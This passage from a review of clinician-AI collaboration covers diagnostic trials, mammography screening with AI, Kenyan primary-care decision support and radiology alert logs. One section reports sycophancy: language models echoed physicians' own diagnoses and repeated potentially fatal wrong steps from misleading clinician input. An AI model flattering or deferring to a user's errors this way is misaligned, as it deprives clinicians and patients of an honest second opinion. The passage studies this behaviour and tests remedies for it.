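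In the same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians described how they would manage the patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but took about two minutes longer per case. That would add about 40 minutes to a day with 20 patients, so a physician could reasonably consult GPT-4 for difficult cases, but probably not for all of them. The physicians with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*.

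Far stronger models than GPT-4 now exist. Bokov and colleagues compared second opinions from eight models on difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol led on every component. No clinicians used those opinions to make decisions, so the comparison can't show how much a better model would help a physician. A physician would probably score higher with a better model, but the model alone would also score higher, and the combination would have to beat that higher score to outperform the AI.

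### AI as a first or second opinion

Goh's group and others then tried to improve the collaboration between physicians and AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case, set out where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own (AI-first order). The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis (clinician-first order). Each physician had an hour for up to six cases.

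Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87% on a sample of 30 of its answers, not significantly more than either group of physicians who used it. These results go against Sánchez's conclusion that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez based that conclusion on Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, described in the review as the only randomised trial on the question.

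The 75% came from the clinician-first group's first answers. That group's 6.8-point improvement is therefore a before-and-after difference in the same people, and some of it might have occurred if they had just looked at the case again without AI. The AI-first group's 9.9-point advantage (confidence interval 4.7 to 15) is a difference between separate groups of physicians, so it doesn't have this problem.

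Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, and physicians without AI scored almost the same in both. They attribute the better results with AI to the collaborative design, which is plausible, but the trials differed in other ways. Only 8% of Everett's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A member of Everett's team also showed participants how to paste the whole case into the system, and giving the model the full case may have improved the results a lot.

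Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

The advice in this experiment was mostly good, so a sequence that made physicians follow it more would raise their scores. With worse software, the same influence would lower them. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that clinicians should decide first to protect themselves against wrong advice. In the clinician-first group, AI advice raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%, mostly by a single point. Everett and colleagues did not measure how many of the decreases would have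 harmed a patient.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, also compared giving AI advice after clinicians had first assessed a case themselves (serial use) with giving it from the start (concurrent use). The system, PULSE, combines a medically trained language model with a search of the scientific literature. The test used 82 difficult endocrinology cases.

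Working alone, PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists, 23% for residents and 66% for a senior specialist. The last figure comes from one person, so it is weak evidence about senior specialists in general. Five junior specialists also made their own diagnoses and then reviewed PULSE's output. Each physician corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses, but they sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion instead.

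The value of advice probably depends on the disease as well as the timing. Junior specialists' accuracy fell to 26% for the rarest diseases, while PULSE's accuracy did not decline significantly with rarity. Junior specialists therefore have the most to gain from advice about diseases they have rarely seen, although they also have the least experience for judging it. Huang and colleagues found that both junior and senior specialists spent more time on harder cases, while residents showed only a weak tendency to do so. Residents who don't recognise a hard case may not know when to examine the AI's answer more carefully.

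The meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies found that considering the AI's output alongside the clinician's own assessment worked better than passing the case between clinician and AI in sequence. Everett and colleagues' results are in the same direction. A hospital whose main worry is a rare but disastrous wrong output can't use either result to decide what to do.

### A voice assistant in simulated consultations

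In all of these trials, physicians read prepared cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians instead held spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, further questions and suggestions for the physical examination.

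Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, an improvement of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). They listed it first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

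To look for overreliance, the team also ran the assistant in the background of the other consultations, where the physicians couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Overreliance would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference of 17 percentage points wasn't statistically significant.

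The 38.8% also means that physicians often made the same mistake as the software without having seen its answer, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. Shared mistakes limit how accurate a doctor and software can be together. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example is still right in 70% of all cases but wrong in 60% of the cases that the software gets wrong. Even if she chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, they would be right in only 88% of cases instead of 94%.

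Several features of the simulation favoured the assistant. Physicians without it could not look anything up, the cases were chosen for their difficulty, and both the assistant and the simulated patients ran on versions of GPT-4o. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations. Cusacovich and colleagues call the study a stress test, not an estimate of how well the assistant would work in ordinary practice.

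The table puts these results side by side. The measures differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | What the score measures | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning (median) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-first | Diagnostic reasoning (mean) | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician-first | Diagnostic reasoning (mean) | 75% | 87% | 82% |
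| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | Not in the main comparison | 74.6% |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* | Explanations rated 4 or higher | 65% | 53% | 85% |

### When the clinician's opinion changes the AI's answer

A physician's own answers can also distort the AI's advice. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes Everett and colleagues' instructions to the AI, which told it to analyse each case independently "BEFORE making any consideration" of the physician's input. But physicians in the clinician-first group pasted in their own answers together with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from that group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list matched a physician's three diagnoses in only 3% of cases.

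Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Some physicians may have taken the agreement as confirmation of their diagnoses.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 versions that differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model received the cases under three separate conditions: alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a list that omitted the correct diagnosis and included some harmful steps.

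With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Because that list already contained the correct diagnosis, a model could improve just by copying it, and the expert would then learn nothing from the reply. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate copying from better reasoning.

With the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it. Newer models are less easily misled, at least when they have time to reason, but most of the versions tested still did significantly worse with the misleading list.

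The models also repeated, on average, 32% of the wrong steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

An opinion influenced in this way is less useful as a second opinion. Suppose again that the doctor is right in 70% of cases and the software in 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis a quarter of the time. If they agree, the diagnosis is correct about 97% of the time. Now suppose that the software simply repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases. When they agree, the diagnosis is correct only 80% of the time, though the doctor would probably feel just as reassured as before. The software also contradicts half as many of her mistakes.

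Lopez and colleagues tested some remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists in three newer models and kept the benefit of expert lists. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. These were simulations without physicians, so they don't show whether doctors would have acted on the harmful steps.

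A simpler precaution would be to send the case to the model without the doctor's opinion, save the model's answer, and only then ask it to compare that answer with the doctor's opinion. This is safer than including the opinion from the start and telling the model to ignore it. It would not fully solve the problem in a live consultation, where the doctor's questions determine what the patient says and therefore what information the software receives.

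### Dividing the work

If clinicians add little to software that outperforms them, a hospital could divide the work so that each does what they do best. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that many of the decision experiments might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly superior. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. Their combined result favoured the division by 0.22, with a confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.87.

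A hospital could also divide the cases between the software and the clinician. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases are routine and 40 are difficult. The software is right in 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the difficult ones, and the clinician is right in 85% and 75%. Either alone would get 81 cases right. If the software took the routine cases and the clinician took the difficult ones, they would get 87 right, and the clinician would have 60 fewer cases to see.

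The hospital would need a way to recognise the difficult cases beforehand. If it sent 10% of each type to the wrong reader, the total would fall to about 86, still better than clinicians or software alone. But a difficult case sent to the software would get no human check, so how serious and reversible those errors were would matter more than the overall score. Everett and colleagues describe a machine-learning method, tested on data from pathologists, that trains a model to perform best where people are weakest and to learn when to defer to them. Screening programmes have divided the reading of real patients' images between clinicians and software.

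Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and erodes their expertise. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators implies the same danger. In the example above, if the clinician's accuracy on difficult cases fell from 75% to 60% because she no longer saw routine ones, the combined total would drop back to 81 and the benefit would disappear. Toma and Yusupov argue from general considerations and do not measure such a decline. Requiring a minimum number of cases without AI, as Ong and colleagues propose, could guard against it but would use up some of the time the hospital had hoped to save.

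### What written cases leave out

Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that these experiments test the part of medicine that suits language models best. A written case already contains the relevant history, examination findings and test results. In practice, a doctor has to notice that a patient is short of breath, ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and decide which tests to order. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these skills instead of assessing them, and that models trained on similar written cases may have had an unfair advantage.

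This objection applies mainly to the scores for AI alone. Someone with medical training had examined each patient and chosen which findings to write down, so the AI was not really working alone. Lopez and colleagues point to a related result from outside the clinic, in which language models that did well by themselves sometimes failed to help members of the public identify their conditions. A model can answer a well-prepared case well and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know which facts to mention.

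The objection applies less to the comparison between physicians with and without AI, because both groups received the same prepared information. The benefit could still shrink in practice, where physicians have less time to read the advice and may enter incomplete information. In the voice simulation, which partly tested history-taking, physicians still did better with the assistant, but they could not see or touch the patient and had to ask for examination findings.

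When a scoring guide gives points for only one correct next step, a doctor earns none for finding out what her patient wants. If the AI scores higher, that is a reason to use its advice on the diagnosis and the medical options, but it is very weak evidence about who should make the final choice.

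## Trials in working clinics and screening programmes

Experiments with prepared cases can measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but the people who run a screening programme need to know how many cancers it will miss. The number missed depends on conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Cancers are rare, radiologists read mammograms for hours at a time, and most errors stay hidden until a woman falls ill. A trial in live care includes these conditions, and researchers can follow the patients long enough to find errors nobody noticed at the time.

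A screening trial measures the net effect of using the software. If radiologists overlook more of the cancers that the software misses, as they did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, those missed cancers offset the ones it helps them find. This net effect is what matters to the women screened, but it doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong output.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. For women in the AI group, the process had four steps:

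1. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 (low or intermediate risk) went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 (high risk) went to two.
3. The software marked suspicious areas on the images.
4. The radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. If women normally get two readings each, that leaves about 1.1 readings each, so only about one examination in eight had a second reader.

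A radiologist still read every mammogram and formed her own conclusion with the help of the software's score and marks, so her role was closer to augmentation than to the verification that Olawade and colleagues recommend for cancer screening. But nobody reviewed the score before it determined how many radiologists would read the images.

Data from Norway's screening programme give an idea of the risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the Transpara version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13% would have had only one reader.

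### Interval cancers and the non-inferiority margin

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some were visible on the mammogram but the radiologist missed them, some were not detectable by mammography, and some grew quickly after the screening. Better reading of mammograms can't prevent all interval cancers, but a rise in their number would be a sign of worse screening.

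Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report MASAI's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading (93 cancers).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable, usually because it has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The new method is non-inferior if the confidence interval rules out a difference that large. MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate in the control group was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

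*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, and an 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lund University's headline announcing fewer missed cancers therefore slightly overstates the result.

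The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that screening found. With AI support, there were 6.4 screen-detected and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which gives 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

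Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women than standard reading, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later still, or never. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, raises measured sensitivity without helping the woman.

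The expert panel thinks finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reassuring but not decisive, since some small invasive cancers grow slowly. The next screening round would provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in women from the AI group if AI support had mainly brought diagnoses forward.

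The trial also can't show which part of the process helped, because the AI group had risk scores, marks on the images and a different number of readers at the same time.

### Other ways to share the reading

A programme could instead replace one of the two radiologists with AI. ScreenTrustCAD tested this by having two radiologists and an AI system assess the same mammograms, then comparing pairs of readers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and led to 4% fewer recalls. In routine use, this would halve the number of initial human readings. The remaining radiologist would read the mammograms independently rather than check the AI's assessment.

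PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but they could choose to use a viewer with two AI features. The first tagged examinations as "normal" if the software rated them highly unsuspicious. The second, a "safety net", alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram clear that the software rated highly suspicious. Radiologists who used the viewer therefore saw the AI's reassuring results before making their own judgement and its warnings only afterwards.

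In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The follow-up was too short to show how many of the alerts they rejected were also correct.

In PRAIM, an observational study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it after statistical adjustment, an increase of 17.6%, while recalls hardly changed. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, so the AI group had fewer cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. The correction held up in several tests, but without it the increase was about 8%, less than half the reported figure. Vara, the company that makes the software, is among the paper's affiliations.

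In PRAIM, about 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Overdiagnosis is therefore a larger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

AI can also be a third reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) studied 15,356 women at six sites in one German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. If either found it suspicious, or if the software gave a score of 10, they discussed the case with a programme director, and all three could then see the AI output. At this stage, the radiologists were verifying the software's findings.

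The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software added 10. Finding those 10 required 861 more case discussions and 149 more recalls. The software also missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a type with a better outlook. Removing one radiologist would have lost four or five cancers but kept the software's 10. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential.

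| Arrangement | Radiologists' role | Human reading that remains | Cancers found, compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Read every case with a score and marks | 56% of readings | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI plus one radiologist | Reads independently of the AI | Half of the initial readings | 4% more |
| PRAIM | Read every case; the AI questions some all-clears | All readings | 17.6% more |
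| PRAIM, if nobody read "normal" cases (modelled) | Read only the other cases | 43% of readings | 16.7% more |
| Third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | Read independently, then check the AI's findings | All readings, plus 61% more discussions | 9.5% more |

The studies differed in their software, their methods and the women screened, so the percentages can't be compared directly. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled three randomised or paired trials and found 13% more cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomised studies gave a more precise estimate of 22% more cancers. They warn that confounding would produce this pattern, and they put most weight on the MASAI trial.

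### Varying the amount of reading by case

The four-role scheme assigns one human role to all cancer screening. The MASAI trial instead varied the amount of human reading according to each woman's estimated risk. This fits the review model, because a second reading is more likely to change the result for a high-risk mammogram than for one with almost no chance of cancer.

PRAIM's data help show what would happen if a programme left the lowest-risk mammograms unread. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal". They spent a mean of 39 seconds on each, so reading them all once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. A second reader would double that time. Reading these examinations also led to 1,905 recalls, nearly all for women without cancer.

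A careful reader might have found more than those 20 cancers, though. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or about 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the difference if the tag made radiologists less attentive, but so could chance, given such small numbers, or the radiologists' choice of viewer. Data on interval cancers would help to settle the question, and a programme should seek them before it stops having radiologists read these mammograms.

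### Deaths and other screening programmes

None of these studies shows whether AI support prevents deaths from breast cancer, and even MASAI is too small to do so. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. Suppose that three in ten women with an interval cancer would die of it, and that AI-supported screening prevented all the deaths those 11 cancers would have caused. That would mean about three fewer deaths among 53,000 women, too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers would also have to wait many years to count the deaths. Interval cancers are a useful early measure, but they leave out any benefit or harm from the extra cancers found at screening.

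Researchers disagree somewhat about how easily other programmes could copy MASAI. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Lund University's announcement that starting is easy and in principle only requires adding the software to existing IT systems. Ciurescu and colleagues think each programme should first validate the software on its own data. They pooled 14 studies of AI systems working alone to estimate the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. The average was 89%, but they estimated that a new programme could get anything from 73% to 96%.

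Validation also has to continue after software updates. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for an older version. Such an update changes which women get a second reader, even if the programme keeps the same rule. MASAI's reduction in workload would not apply where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to remove.

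### Software that comments on the clinician's plan

In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o. The officer records the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment as usual. When she leaves one of these fields, the software reviews her entry and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert. She can open or ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, though she does not have to change her plan.

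This reverses the usual roles in verification, because the clinician always produces an answer first and the software then checks it. Timing mattered in the design. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o,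 funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

On its own, the tool had little effect at first. The software also ran invisibly for officers without access, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts. Penda then introduced coaching and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell substantially. The proportion of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers improved their own practice, although some may have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

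Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, it is weak evidence of an effect either way. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

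Expert reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, which fits the results of Korom and colleagues' earlier study. A plausible explanation for the unchanged outcomes is that most errors in primary care don't cause a treatment failure within two weeks, because many patients recover anyway. In the earlier study, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. At that rate, it would have prevented about 260 errors in the trial's AI group, but only about 100 patients in each group had a treatment failure.

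Some errors matter much later, so a 14-day measure of treatment failure could easily fail to capture the benefit of avoiding them. For example, a clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would normally have missed an infant's possible heart defect, and she credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial's team estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

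Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They ignored at least 150 sound alerts, even if they also ignored every alert rated below "mostly safe". The main problem was therefore that officers disregarded good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Unlike in the earlier study, officers got no extra incentives to respond to alerts, so this trial may be a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply installs such a tool.

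The effect could be larger elsewhere, because Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the team's caution that the results still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. A newer model than GPT-4o might also give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

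### A chatbot's report before the consultation

PreA, a chatbot tested at two hospitals in western China, asks patients about their symptoms and history before they see a specialist. It then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. This is augmentation in AI-first order, with the complication that the software also collects the information its advice depends on.

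In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot, PreA, alone, use it with help from staff, or see one of 111 specialists without it. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Patients found communication easier, but the trial didn't establish whether more of them received the right diagnosis.

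Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's content. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who hadn't, but it did no better than chance. The team calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

This is good evidence that doctors didn't paste the chatbot's text into their notes, but the trial's design had made that difficult. The team had doctors read the report on the patient's phone specifically to prevent copying. A doctor could still adopt the suggested diagnosis and write it in her own words. If PreA changed some diagnoses from one common illness to another, the notes as a whole might look much the same.

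Comparing individual diagnoses is more informative. The chatbot's report and the doctor's notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the doctor recorded no diagnosis. So when doctors wrote down a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than nine times out of ten. They may have agreed because the chatbot was right, or because they had read its answer first. Tao and colleagues could have tested this by having the control patients use the chatbot too and hiding its reports from the doctors, much as Penda ran AI Consult invisibly. If the doctors' diagnoses matched the hidden reports just as often, seeing the reports probably had little influence on the doctors.

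## Records of AI alerts and findings in daily hospital use

Trials usually end after a year or two, but a hospital may use the same software for much longer. Its computers log each AI output, when it appeared, who opened it and what that person did next. Researchers can use these logs to see how clinicians carry out a role a policy assigns them, and whether that changes between the first year and the third. Before-and-after studies compare patients treated before the hospital started using the software with patients treated afterwards.

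Neither kind of record can show by itself what the software caused, because staff, patients and treatments change over the same months. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a useful alert also changes the records researchers would use to judge it. If software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated, and nurses prevent 20 of those deteriorations, the log shows 20 correct predictions instead of 40. The software then looks less accurate because the nurses acted on its alerts.

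Some study designs come closer to showing causation. A hospital group can switch the software on at its sites in random order, or researchers can compare patients just above and just below an alert threshold. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which a high risk score triggered a meeting between a nurse and a physician. Patients just above the threshold should be much like those just below it, but escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points less common in the group above. The alert and the meeting probably caused that difference, at least for patients near the threshold.

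### Five years of pulmonary embolism flags

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 chest scans for suspected embolism, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an American health system. The sites introduced AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

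In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the software's alert arrived. She was therefore reading the scan herself when the alert provided a second opinion. This is closer to augmentation than to the intended workflow, in which the software triages the scans and the radiologist verifies its findings.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from their patients' later results that the flags were usually right, in which case their trust was justified. Or they may have checked the flags less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals' concern about missed diagnoses and liability may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the software, whether or not it was right.

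Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many flags were false, which the study didn't measure. Suppose 15 in every 100 were false. First-year radiologists, who rejected 30, must have dismissed at least 15 real clots, while second-year radiologists, who rejected 12, must have accepted at least three false flags. In that case, the drop in rejections could have been a large improvement. But if 30 in every 100 were false, the first-year radiologists could have been right every time, and the second-year radiologists must have accepted at least 18 false flags.

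Follow-up scans give limited evidence on whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's positive flags. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that radiologists had rejected a positive flag on the first scan for only 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that 17 of the 26 had no clot and that eight had a clot. The 17 clear scans suggest that many rejections were correct. Radiologists may have missed the eight clots on the first scan, or the clots may have formed later.

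The returning patients probably weren't typical either, since most people who recover don't need another scan. More importantly, a second scan can't easily reveal automation bias, which would show up among the flags that radiologists accepted. If a patient without a clot receives blood thinners because of a false flag, her clear follow-up scan makes the treatment look successful. To settle the question, a panel of radiologists could reread a sample of scans with accepted and rejected flags from each year without seeing the software's output.

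The findings for scans without a flag are more reassuring. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in only 2% to 3% of these scans, but these cases made up about 15% of all the embolisms they diagnosed during the AI period. The 2% to 3% rate hardly changed over the five years, so there is no sign that radiologists gradually stopped looking for clots the software had missed. They might still have found more without the software, as the readers did in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

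### Volume, mortality and differences between radiologists

The mean number of these scans that each radiologist read in a month rose from 5.3 before the software to 10.4 afterwards. Ten scans are still a small part of a radiologist's month, so the rise doesn't show a large gain in overall productivity. Fewer radiologists signed such scans in the AI period (187, compared with 309), so the hospitals may have given this work to a smaller group. The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours, but that includes waiting for the scanner, so it doesn't measure reading time.

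Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report no change in patient mortality, but their table shows that 30-day mortality rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. One-year mortality hardly changed (11.71% before and 11.84% after). These figures are unadjusted, the AI period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%, so the rise doesn't show that the software harmed patients. The figures are also poor evidence that it was safe.

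Some radiologists rejected half of their flags, while the median radiologist eventually rejected none. Part of this spread must be due to chance, because many radiologists saw few flags. A radiologist reading the median 5.4 scans a month would see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had a 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about 41% of those who saw seven flags would reject none.

The rejection rate is also a poor measure of how carefully a radiologist checked. Radiologists who seldom moved the cursor over the alert's image rejected about 19% of flags, as did those who moved it there often, while a group in between rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and the second examined them critically. The log can't confirm this because it records every look at an alert as lasting one minute.

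### From sepsis alert to treatment

Olawade and colleagues use sepsis prediction in intensive care as an example of human-in-command. The software recalculates a patient's risk as new vital signs and test results enter the record, and sends an alert when the risk crosses a threshold. A nurse or physician then reviews the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. If they confirm it, a physician decides whether to order antibiotics, fluids and further tests. The alert is only a suggestion, so the physician keeps full formal authority.

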